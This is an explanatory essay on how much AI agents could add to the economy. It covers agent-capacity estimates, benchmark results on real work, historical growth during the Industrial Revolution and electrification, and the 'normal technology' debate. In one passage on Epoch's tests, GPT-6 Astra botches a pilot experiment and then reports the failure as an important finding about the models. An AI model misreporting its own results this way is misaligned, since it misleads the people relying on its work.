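Li and Bye's totals also assume that every chip runs agents. In practice developers use many chips to train models and run experiments, and Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to something other than frontier AI. In estimating how much the agents might earn, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of computing power serves paying customers. That would leave 28 to 140 million full-time equivalents, still within a factor of three or so of the American knowledge workforce. Delays in building datacentres would postpone even this smaller total.

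A developer that uses agents for its own research may devote an even smaller share of its chips to running them. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected the leading company to run about a million copies of a superhuman AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of its computing power. Experiments would take about 35%, since researchers who think faster also want to test more ideas.

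Running around the clock, Dean's million copies would match 210 million full-time workers, but that figure depends on the assumed speed of human thought. Each copy thinks at 500 words a second, and Dean assumed a person thinks at 10, which makes a copy 50 times as fast. Using Epoch's figure of 380 words a minute for human thought, a copy would be nearly 80 times as fast.

### How fast capacity is growing

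The number of agents that the world could run has been growing faster than its raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 could together run 4.6 times as many agents as those sold by a year earlier, while their total peak arithmetic speed was only 2.6 times as high.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an index Li built to compare chips on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives further details. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a stored record of 262,000 tokens and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Capacity grew an estimated 4.2 to 5.1 times over the year, a 90% range that reflects uncertainty about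 sales and the mix of chips. By mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, supplied about 73% of the capacity to run agents but only half of the peak computing power.

This measures potential rather than work done. When Epoch tested the model Kimi K3 on a GB300, it got about half the throughput the index predicted. The index counts a GB300 as eight H200s, whereas AA-AgentPerf put the ratio at about 41. Anyone counting agents therefore has to choose between very different conversion rates, even for two chips from the same company.

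Growth in agent capacity will probably slow. The jump from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large, and Epoch expects Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, to have only about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per chip. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in the total. Even 3.3-fold annual growth would be far faster than that of any human workforce, and that figure excludes improvements that let a model do the same work with fewer tokens or less memory.

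### What an hour of an agent's work is worth

A full-time equivalent measures hours, so Li and Bye's totals equal the number of useful workers only if an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's. Epoch's earlier figures allow a rough check. In 2025 GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do an hour of a programmer's work. At 50 tokens a second, that would take between about half an hour and five and a half hours. Treating the two kinds of hour as equal is therefore a reasonable guess for tasks that the agent completes. The guess doesn't cover tasks that the agent fails, and later models may use tokens quite differently.

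Evidence on failure varies greatly with the kind of work. METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The best model of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks with answers that a tester can check.

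The Remote Labor Index covers work that is harder to judge. It gives agents real freelance projects in fields like architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, about twice the rate of the next best model. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times the best rate thirteen months earlier, though the professional still did better on most projects.

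Epoch has also tested agents on its own work, including designing graphics and planning research projects, to the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A manager would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision, so the score is not the share of work that was ready to use.

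The mistakes were often errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but still drew a chart too cluttered to read easily. It did make basic charts well enough that Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated it. Three weeks later, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard.

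These are the tasks of one small research organisation, and its staff know exactly what they want, which may make them stricter than many employers. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work and admires the same model, reached a similar verdict in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He describes how it turned a small keyboard on his desk into a working games console at the first attempt, without public instructions. He judged it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but uneven, and still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also noted that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

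Checking accounts for much of the difference between software and the rest. Suppose that a task takes a person *h* hours, that an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and that someone needs *r* hours to tell whether it has. If the person does the work by hand whenever the agent fails, the expected time is:

*r* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

This is less than *h* only when *r* is less than *p* × *h*. At METR's 50% success rate on a 27-hour programming task, the agent saves time if checking takes under 13.5 hours, and automatic tests can often do most of the checking in minutes. At a 41% success rate on a ten-hour design project, checking must take less than about four hours, which is usually easy for a picture and harder for a data analysis. An error like GPT-6 Astra's takes a long time to catch because a checker can find it only by reviewing how the experiment was set up.

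The 41% is a share of projects, though, so multiplying it by 700 million full-time equivalents would not give the real number of workers. Once employers learn which projects agents do well, they can send them only those, and the agents' hours on such work may be worth as much as a professional's or more. The amount of suitable work then limits the useful workforce. If agents could reliably do a fifth of what America's 100 million knowledge workers do now, 20 million full-time equivalents would be enough to do all that work. The rest of the 700 million would be useful only if people wanted far more of that work once it became cheap, or if agents learned to do the other four-fifths.

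## Ten times the Industrial Revolution: size and speed of growth

Counting AI workers gives an amount of labour, and converting that to a rate of economic growth takes further assumptions. Demis Hassabis instead compares the whole change with the Industrial Revolution. In August 2025 he told The Guardian that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse (2025) reported in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*. By the spring of 2026 he had dropped the "maybe", and The Decoder quoted him as expecting the change to unfold "over a decade instead of a century". In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he multiplied the two tens, called AI "like a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution" and added that this was probably an underestimate. In his July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the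 Dawning of a New Age*, he returned to a more cautious "perhaps" and wrote that AI was much more like the discovery of electricity or fire than like the internet.

Hassabis is talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), not today's products. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal that he expected it in two to three years, while a few months earlier he had said three to five, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). If his decade starts when AGI arrives, it covers most of the 2030s.

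Many economists now make a looser version of the claim. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement signed in July 2026 by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories gave no multiple. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

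### How large the Industrial Revolution was

Economic historians usually measure the Industrial Revolution by British output per person. Nobody compiled national accounts at the time, so they reconstruct them from other records. For farming, they multiply the acreage of each crop by yields taken from farmers' own accounts. For industry and services they use evidence such as the number of blast furnaces in operation, the tonnage of merchant shipping and the government's revenue. Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, surveys this work and gives the following growth rates for Great Britain, in per cent a year:

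| Period | Output | Population | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 to 1750s | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 1750s to 1800s | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 1800s to 1850s | 2.08 | 1.34 | 0.74 |

Compounding the last two rows shows that total output rose about fivefold over the classic century of industrialisation, from the 1750s to the 1850s. The population nearly tripled, so output per person rose only about 1.8-fold. That is an average of 0.59% a year, which people in a rich country today would consider a serious problem.

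Historians used to believe that growth was much faster, based on the estimates Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised these sharply downwards and restated their version in 1992, and later work has broadly kept the lower figures. Historians know more about how rich Britain was in the middle of the nineteenth century than in 1750, so slower growth in between implies that the country was already fairly rich in 1750.

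England's output per person had grown faster than this before. By Broadberry's figures, it grew 0.76% a year in the half-century after the Black Death and 0.82% a year in the second half of the seventeenth century. But the population fell in both periods, very steeply after the Black Death, which left more land and equipment for each survivor. In the nineteenth century, output per person grew while the population rose quickly, and that growth continued. Broadberry concludes that the Industrial Revolution was less about growing faster than about avoiding periods in which the economy shrank.

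People living through the Industrial Revolution would have found its growth hard to see. Someone who worked from 1760 to 1800 saw output per person rise by about a fifth in forty years, and workers' earnings grew more slowly than their output. In 1798, about halfway through the Industrial Revolution, Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep wiping out gains in living standards. Observers close to the factories had the opposite impression, including Robert Owen, who claimed a forty-fold increase in productive power. Both views had some basis, since industrial output grew by 3% a year between 1801 and 1851 while farm output grew by 0.74%.

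Bad harvests, wars and trade slumps also hid the trend. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trends to annual figures from 1270 to 1913 and found that fluctuations in growth were much larger than any change in the underlying rate. Over the six centuries, output per person in a given year typically differed from their model's prediction by about 5%, although these disturbances became smaller over time. Trend growth between 1707 and 1822 was only 0.27% a year, so it took about twenty years to match one typical disturbance. When they used a flexible smoothing method, the margin of error was so wide that no two periods differed significantly.

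The break becomes clear when Crafts and Mills fit straight-line trends to long periods. Output per person grew 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% from then until 1707, 0.27% until 1822 and 1.03% after that. They chose the break dates by eye, guided by the historians' account, so 1822 is approximate. Still, it falls about forty years after Watt started selling engines to millers, so steam power had little visible effect on the national trend during those decades.

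Historians still disagree about how much incomes grew before the Industrial Revolution. Gregory Clark, who estimates national income from wages, rents and profits, finds that incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years before. Broadberry objects that Clark assumes people always worked the same number of days a year, when by the eighteenth century they were probably working many more. On Clark's figures, Britain had much less earlier progress to build on when it industrialised.

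### What "ten times" could mean

With 1.8-fold as the size of one Industrial Revolution, Hassabis's phrase can be turned into a growth rate in several ways. These all apply to a single decade:

| Reading | Output per person after ten years | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| The same rise, in a tenth of the time | 1.8 times | 6% |
| Ten times the percentage gain (800% instead of 80%) | 9 times | 25% |
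| An annual growth rate a hundred times as high | about 100 times | 59% |
| Ten Industrial Revolutions, one after another | 357 times | 80% |

The top row uses only the "ten times faster" half of the claim. China's output per person grew faster than 6% a year for about three decades after 1978 as it caught up with richer countries, but no country at the technological frontier has done this. Growth of 25% a year would be close to what economists call *explosive growth*, in which world output grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. No large economy has grown that fast for a decade. In the last row, each year would bring as much proportional change as Britain had between the 1750s and the 1850s. Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20% a year lies between the first two rows, so he and Hassabis could roughly agree or disagree enormously.

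The starting figure is uncertain too. Crafts and Mills's trend of 1.03% a year after 1822 would raise output per person 2.8-fold in a century, and the same rise in a decade takes 11% a year. If the Industrial Revolution is measured by the growth of the whole economy, the starting figure is the fivefold rise in total output, which takes about 18% a year in a decade. Even the most modest reading therefore ranges from 6 to 18% a year, depending on the century and the measure.

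Hassabis might reply that he never meant GDP. At Stanford he said he was always a little astounded when economists asked him where AI was showing up in GDP, because he thought they should be planning for ten Industrial Revolutions. He expects a "post-scarcity" world that will need a new kind of economics. GDP does leave out much that people would value in that world, such as extra years of healthy life. But "ten times" has to refer to some measure, and other measures of the Industrial Revolution are even harder to multiply. Farming's share of British employment fell about 13 percentage points, from 36.8% in 1759 to 23.5% in 1841. The same fall at ten times the speed would take about eight years, but a fall ten times as large would be 133 percentage points, which is impossible.

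So we can't derive a growth forecast from the phrase. It does show that Hassabis expects a bigger change than almost any economic forecaster does, and thinks governments have years rather than generations to prepare.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about uploaded minds, tried to get an actual number out of history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, treats the economic past as a few long periods, or modes, each with its own constant growth rate. He started with estimates of world output going back to one million BC by the economist Brad De Long. He replaced the oldest of these with figures based on genetic evidence about early human populations, and fitted a curve that combines three modes:

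| Mode | Time for world output to double | Began to dominate | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry looks strange because, in Hanson's model, industry took over gradually. His curve allows for both sudden and gradual changes of mode. Farming replaced hunting fairly sharply, perhaps because they competed for the same land and labour. But better farming freed workers for factories, and factory technology improved farming, so the change from farming to industry was long and slow. By this account the world economy of 2000, which Hanson took to be doubling about every 15 years, was still only partway to the industrial rate.

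Farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output about 140 times as fast as farming output. Hanson also compared the hunting economy with the evolution of animal brains. The largest brains had doubled in size every 34 million years, and the hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast. If the next growth mode speeds up by one of these ratios, the economy will double every nine to sixteen days (6.3 years divided by 250, 150 or 140). In Hanson's illustration of such a transition, which starts in 2041, the economy grows by a larger factor within six years than it had in the previous two million years.

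His dates for the next transition are much less precise. If industry lasted as many doublings as hunting or farming, the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when he revised the paper. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120.

The main weakness is how few transitions there have been. The series has 54 data points, but the forecast of the next growth rate depends on three ratios, and one of those compares brains with economies. Small changes in how Hanson described the past also changed the forecast a lot. A version with four modes, in which industry doubles every 15 years, fitted the data almost as well and gave a next doubling time of a few weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), an early announcement of the work, gave a range of one month to four years.

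The ancient data are also poor. De Long estimated early output from population, assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per person, so most of his "world output" series is a guess at the number of people. Broadberry describes even the historian Angus Maddison's widely used figures for the centuries before 1870 as containing a good deal of "guesstimation", and research in medieval records has since raised estimates of western European incomes substantially. Hanson's ratios are so large that these errors affect his results less than one might expect. If there had been ten times as many people two million years ago as he assumed, the hunting economy would have doubled about every 360,000 years, and the shortest estimate of the next mode's doubling time would fall from nine days to six.

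Hanson tested his method by fitting it to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The four-mode curve predicted that world output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode curve, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. It has also done poorly since he wrote. It implies that the world economy should have been growing by about 5.5% a year around 2020, and accelerating, but growth has been nearer 3%.

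An earlier extrapolation did worse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population in which growth keeps accelerating, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That Friday has passed, and there are a little over eight billion people. The curve had fitted reasonably well for several thousand years, because a larger population could produce more food and more inventions and so support a still larger one. It stopped working when richer families chose to have fewer children. Hanson's version avoids infinity, but it too contains no reason for the pattern to continue. He does suggest some possible reasons, for instance that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. He also noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, long before the world economy grew at anything like that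 rate, so the industrial mode may have begun with a new way of sharing knowledge. But he calls this evidence weak, and it does not show what would start the next mode.

Some economists doubt that even the industrial period had a constant growth rate. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity rises by a similar amount each year, not by a similar percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, growth is 2% at first but only 1% once productivity reaches 200. Philippon finds that the yearly gain became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and the first two dates are close to Crafts and Mills's breaks. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that this model forecasts productivity better than the usual exponential one. On this view AI might well bring another step up, but the last three steps give no reason to expect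 doubling times to shrink a hundredfold. This evidence is about productivity, though, so it does not bear on the difference between hunters and farmers, which was mostly in how fast their populations grew.

Hanson's best defence is that his forecast is no more fantastic than a correct forecast would have seemed before either of the earlier transitions. A farmer in 5000 BC had no reason to expect the world economy to double within a lifetime. This is an argument for what forecasters call the *outside view*, predicting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details of the present one. Here it is useful as a check on the assumption that growth of 2 or 3% a year is normal, because growth at that pace has lasted for only about 150 years, a tiny part of human history. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* uses the long-run curve in this way but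 adds a cause: the world now has a far larger surplus beyond basic needs than ever before, and investors are putting much of it into AI.

It is hard to decide which past cases AI resembles. Growth jumped with both farming and industry, but in the richest countries it stayed at around 2% a year as electricity and the computer spread. Hanson's curve cannot settle which group AI belongs with. I would treat it as a good reason not to rule out a new growth mode, but not as a good reason to believe in a doubling time of two weeks. Hanson became a little more careful too, and the abstract of the December 2000 version says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

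### Muscle then, thought now

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks that energy was never the most important part of the Industrial Revolution. Steam engines turned coal into motion, but they added little to national productivity until well into the nineteenth century. Invezz's *Why the 2025 Nobel prize in economics is a warning* (2025) explains his argument that eighteenth-century Britain connected "heads and hands". Scientists worked out why things worked, craftsmen and engineers made them work better, and each group learned from the other, so knowledge began to accumulate. His account differs from the usual contrast, in which the Industrial Revolution replaced muscle and AI will replace thought.

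If Mokyr is right, the comparison with AI becomes stronger in one way and weaker in another. It is stronger because a technology that supplies more thinking would act on the cause of modern growth, whereas a better engine only supplied more of one of the things that cause produced. It is weaker because ideas also needed skilled manual work. A good theory of heat was no use to a mill owner until somebody could bore a cylinder accurately enough to hold steam, and AI can supply far less physical work than thinking.

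AI also spreads differently from steam engines. Each new steam engine took nearly as much iron and skilled work as the one before, and it burned coal for as long as it ran. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing. Running the copies takes chips and electricity, but the supply of these has been growing at a rate with no parallel in the 1800s. Britain's population took a century to nearly triple, whereas the number of agents that the world's AI chips could run grew 4.6-fold in one year. This is the best reason to think that an AI transformation could be ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution.

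However, Britain's growth was slow mostly because machinery had not reached much of the work. Between 1801 and 1851 output per worker grew by 1.23% a year in industry, 0.71% in services and only 0.10% in farming, with an average of 0.74% across the whole economy. Even the huge gains in cotton spinning did not raise that average to industry's pace. To fit ten Industrial Revolutions into a decade, AI would have to speed up nearly every kind of work at once, including building, farming and nursing, which it can't do from a datacentre.

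## A new electricity: AI as a general-purpose technology

Steam was slow to raise British growth partly because, as IMF (2025) notes, firms could get its full benefits only by moving workers into factories. Economists class steam, like electricity, as a *general-purpose technology*. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the usual definition in 1995, with three marks:

- **General applicability.** Many industries use the technology as an input or a component.
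- **Technological dynamism.** It keeps getting better or cheaper for a long time, partly because growing sales pay for the improvements.
- **Innovational complementarities.** It makes invention more productive in the industries that adopt it.

The third mark is that the technology's makers and users give each other reasons to innovate. A chipmaker has more reason to improve its chips when many firms are inventing products that need them, and those firms have more reason to invent when they expect better chips. This can speed up progress on both sides, or slow it if each side waits for the other to invest first.

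### Steam, electricity, computers and lasers

Electricity has all three marks. It powers lamps, motors and furnaces, engineers have been improving how it is generated and transmitted for well over a century, and it made possible the refrigerator, the radio and the computer. The computer has them too, but it did not at first. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, say that it clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and that the date of the change is debatable. Steam engines pumped out mines before they drove mills, railways and ships. They took a long time to become good enough for some of these uses, because high-pressure engines spread only after 1850.

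The laser is harder to classify. Astronomers, surgeons and shopkeepers all use lasers, engineers have kept improving them, and lasers have led to many further inventions. But nobody had to reorganise the economy to use them. A supermarket could fit a laser scanner into the till it already had. Some economists define a general-purpose technology partly by its long-lasting effect on the whole economy, which rules the laser out. Bekar and colleagues include the laser, and argue that the definition should leave out such effects, because otherwise nobody could ask whether general-purpose technologies always have them.

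Early formal models of general-purpose technologies implied that a new one would first slow productivity growth and then make it surge. Later models imply neither. So even if AI is plainly a general-purpose technology, we cannot predict from that alone how large its effects will be or how long they will take. The case of the laser suggests that the delay depends on how much people have to rearrange before they can use the technology well.

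Technologies also now qualify for the label easily. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, worried that proposed lists had grown so long that history might not be long enough to contain so many revolutions. The historian Alexander Field pointed out that the cotton gin mattered a great deal though it had only one use, while the felt-tip pen hardly matters despite its very general uses. Bekar and his co-authors exclude the pen because it has close substitutes.

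Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, tested AI against the three marks of a general-purpose technology and called the label premature. They granted that AI was improving quickly and prompting other inventions, but the neural networks of the time were mostly limited to a single task, such as recognising images. Most of that objection no longer applies, because one language model can draft a contract, write a program and translate a manual. Their other argument has held up better. They think AI is more like a large technical system, such as the telephone network, than a single device, because it depends on chips, data, algorithms and the firms that supply each of them. On that view, it is useful to compare AI with the electrical grid as well as the electric motor.

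### The dynamo and the factory

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990) replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. Both shares took roughly twenty more years to reach 50%.

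Edison built his first public generating stations in 1881, and an electric motor probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Factories at the time each ran on one big steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Managers had to place machines in rows beneath the shafts, and an engine breakdown could stop the whole factory.

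At first, factory owners mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. This made sense because a mill could now use cheap water power from some distance away, and small plants often found electricity cheaper than steam. But the savings could not be large, because fuel or purchased electricity was usually only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product.

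From the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way. Managers could shut down one department without stopping the rest, and a typical plant used 20 to 25% less coal. The last step was to put a motor on every machine. Engineers had advised against this for all but the largest machines because the separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of one shared motor.

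Electric driving paid off because factories could remove the shafts that had carried power to their machines. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could move loads anywhere. Buildings could also be lighter because the roof no longer had to support heavy shafting. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric driving. Their output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said that he would have installed the motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

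Electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery rose from under 5% in 1899 to 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Productivity growth lagged behind. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. By Devine's figures, output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years. Electricity already drove most factory machinery when the surge began, but often through group drive and shafts.

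The delay had several causes. Owners did not want to scrap buildings and engines that still worked, so the new layout spread mainly through new plants. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines to carry motors. Cheap power from central stations also became common only after about 1914.

The surge also had causes other than electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year. By the early 1920s industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. David and Wright think that higher wages pushed firms to keep workers longer, choose them more carefully and organise their work better, and that this reinforced the gains from electrification. Using the dynamo to predict how soon AI will raise productivity therefore means assuming that something will have the same effect as the war,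 the immigration laws and the investment boom.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising takes time, and it also distorts the statistics. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a firm adopting a general-purpose technology has to invest in intangible assets that national accounts mostly leave out, such as new procedures, retraining and reorganised data.

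Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year, and it takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI. Statisticians see 100 workers making 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten have also produced a better way of working, but it does not count as output because nobody buys it. The next year all 100 work in production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, although the lasting improvement on the old way of working is 15%, and part of that is the return on the earlier investment in the redesign.

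Measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point in a J-shaped curve. The statistics understate the technology's effect early on and overstate it later. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues corrected American data for the intangible investment that went with computer hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

The J-curve is a good reason not to read too much into weak productivity figures soon after a technology arrives. However, it also makes a disappointing technology easy to excuse, because productivity dips in either case. Telling the two apart would require direct evidence that firms are spending on reorganisation, and later that the firms that spent most gained most.

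### What steam, electricity and computers added

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam, electricity and computers each contributed to growth in output per hour worked. For each technology, he added the effect of the extra equipment per worker to the rise in total factor productivity that came from the technology. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) used this method to compare the three. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) found that steam had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Crafts's later comparisons used computing figures from the growth accountants David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

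| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.40 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers and communications, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

These numbers are small beside most forecasts about AI. In its best nine years, information technology raised output per hour by about 14%. On the most modest reading, Hassabis's "ten times" means output per person growing 6% a year. If growth would otherwise be 2%, AI would have to add 4 percentage points a year, nearly three times as much as information technology did in those nine years.

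But the lag before the peak has shortened with each technology. The peak came about a century after Watt for steam, about forty years after the first factory motors for electricity, and about twenty-five years after the first microprocessor, which Intel released in 1971. Each peak was also higher than the last. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, notes that the lags were substantial for steam and electricity, but does not say the same of computers. Three cases are too few to extrapolate from, but they give little support to the idea that the lag is always forty years.

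Growth accounting may also miss the most important effect. Crafts argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention", which raised the pace of technological progress in the long run. AI might do something similar by making researchers more productive.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor turned this history into a forecast in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They deny that AI is a separate kind of thing, a superintelligent agent that will act on society from outside.

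A technology must pass through invention, innovation and diffusion, which proceed at different speeds. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, training a better language model is invention, building it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion. Rapid invention is little evidence of rapid diffusion. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust forecasts based on exams and benchmarks, which measure progress in methods rather than usefulness at work.

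Secondly, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety limits the spread of AI wherever mistakes can do serious harm. They cite a system that hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the prediction was of little use. Experience like this leads hospitals and regulators to demand slow testing, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI in such fields to lag decades behind what it can do in principle.

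Thirdly, even willing organisations take time to change, as factories did when they adopted the electric motor. Together, these premises imply that the economic effects of AI will take decades. This conclusion depends heavily on the third premise, because an extra ten years of testing in hospitals would not stop AI from transforming advertising or software within five years.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, restated the view with an exception. He holds that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones. He also divided diffusion into two stages, early adoption and adaptation, which is the restructuring of work and institutions around a technology. Adaptation is the slowest stage.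 In his view it takes decades and has not really begun, even among software engineers, who use AI more than almost anyone.

Narayanan's explanation for software is that writing code was never the bottleneck. Engineers first have to decide what to build, and afterwards they have to test, integrate and maintain it and take responsibility for what it does. Coding and debugging were perhaps a third of the work. If AI reduced that third to nothing and the rest stayed the same, engineers would get 1.5 times as much done, but he thinks the work before and after coding is growing.

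He also blames unreliability. His team at Princeton tested models released by three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes giving the same answer twice and coping with small changes in a task, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can hand those tasks over. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, so someone has to check everything. Benchmarks usually don't distinguish these cases. Newer models have come out since July, so the gap may already be narrower.

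Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously but doesn't think it would quickly produce humanlike AI or an economic transformation. Developing a medical treatment, for example, can take 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. He also expects society to remove the barriers to using AI over a couple of decades, even if models stopped improving today.

### The case against the comparison

The most obvious objection is that AI reaches people through the phones and computers they already own, whereas somebody had to build power stations, string cables and install motors before a factory could use electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access is not the same as integration. They are right about factories, where access to current was only the first step. But in giving this answer they concede that one cause of the old delay, the shortage of cheap central power, has a much weaker counterpart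 now.

Another objection is that AI agents can do part of the adoption work. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around itself, an agent can connect two old databases, write the training manual and test whether a new procedure works, even for a small firm that could not afford consultants. Narayanan says that reorganising factories wasn't the electric utility's job, but Devine's history shows that some utilities did a good deal of it. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers, with free engineering and installation, and the head of its sales department, Sarah Sheridan, used engineers to help sell the service. A company that sells AI can offer the same kind of help at a far lower cost per customer.

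There are limits to how much AI agents can speed up adoption. An agent may propose abolishing a department, but a manager still has to approve it, and staff, unions or regulators may resist. Agents also can't document what nobody has told them about how a firm really works. By this argument, adoption becomes much faster where the obstacle is skilled computer work, but no faster where the obstacle is consent or liability.

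New firms may matter more than either side usually allows. Utilities had more success selling power to manufacturers who were building new plants than to those who already generated their own. Similarly, a law firm founded this year around AI agents has no old departments to reorganise and can take business from firms that adapt slowly. The speed of the change then depends on how quickly new firms win customers, which is usually faster than old firms change their habits but slower than software is updated.

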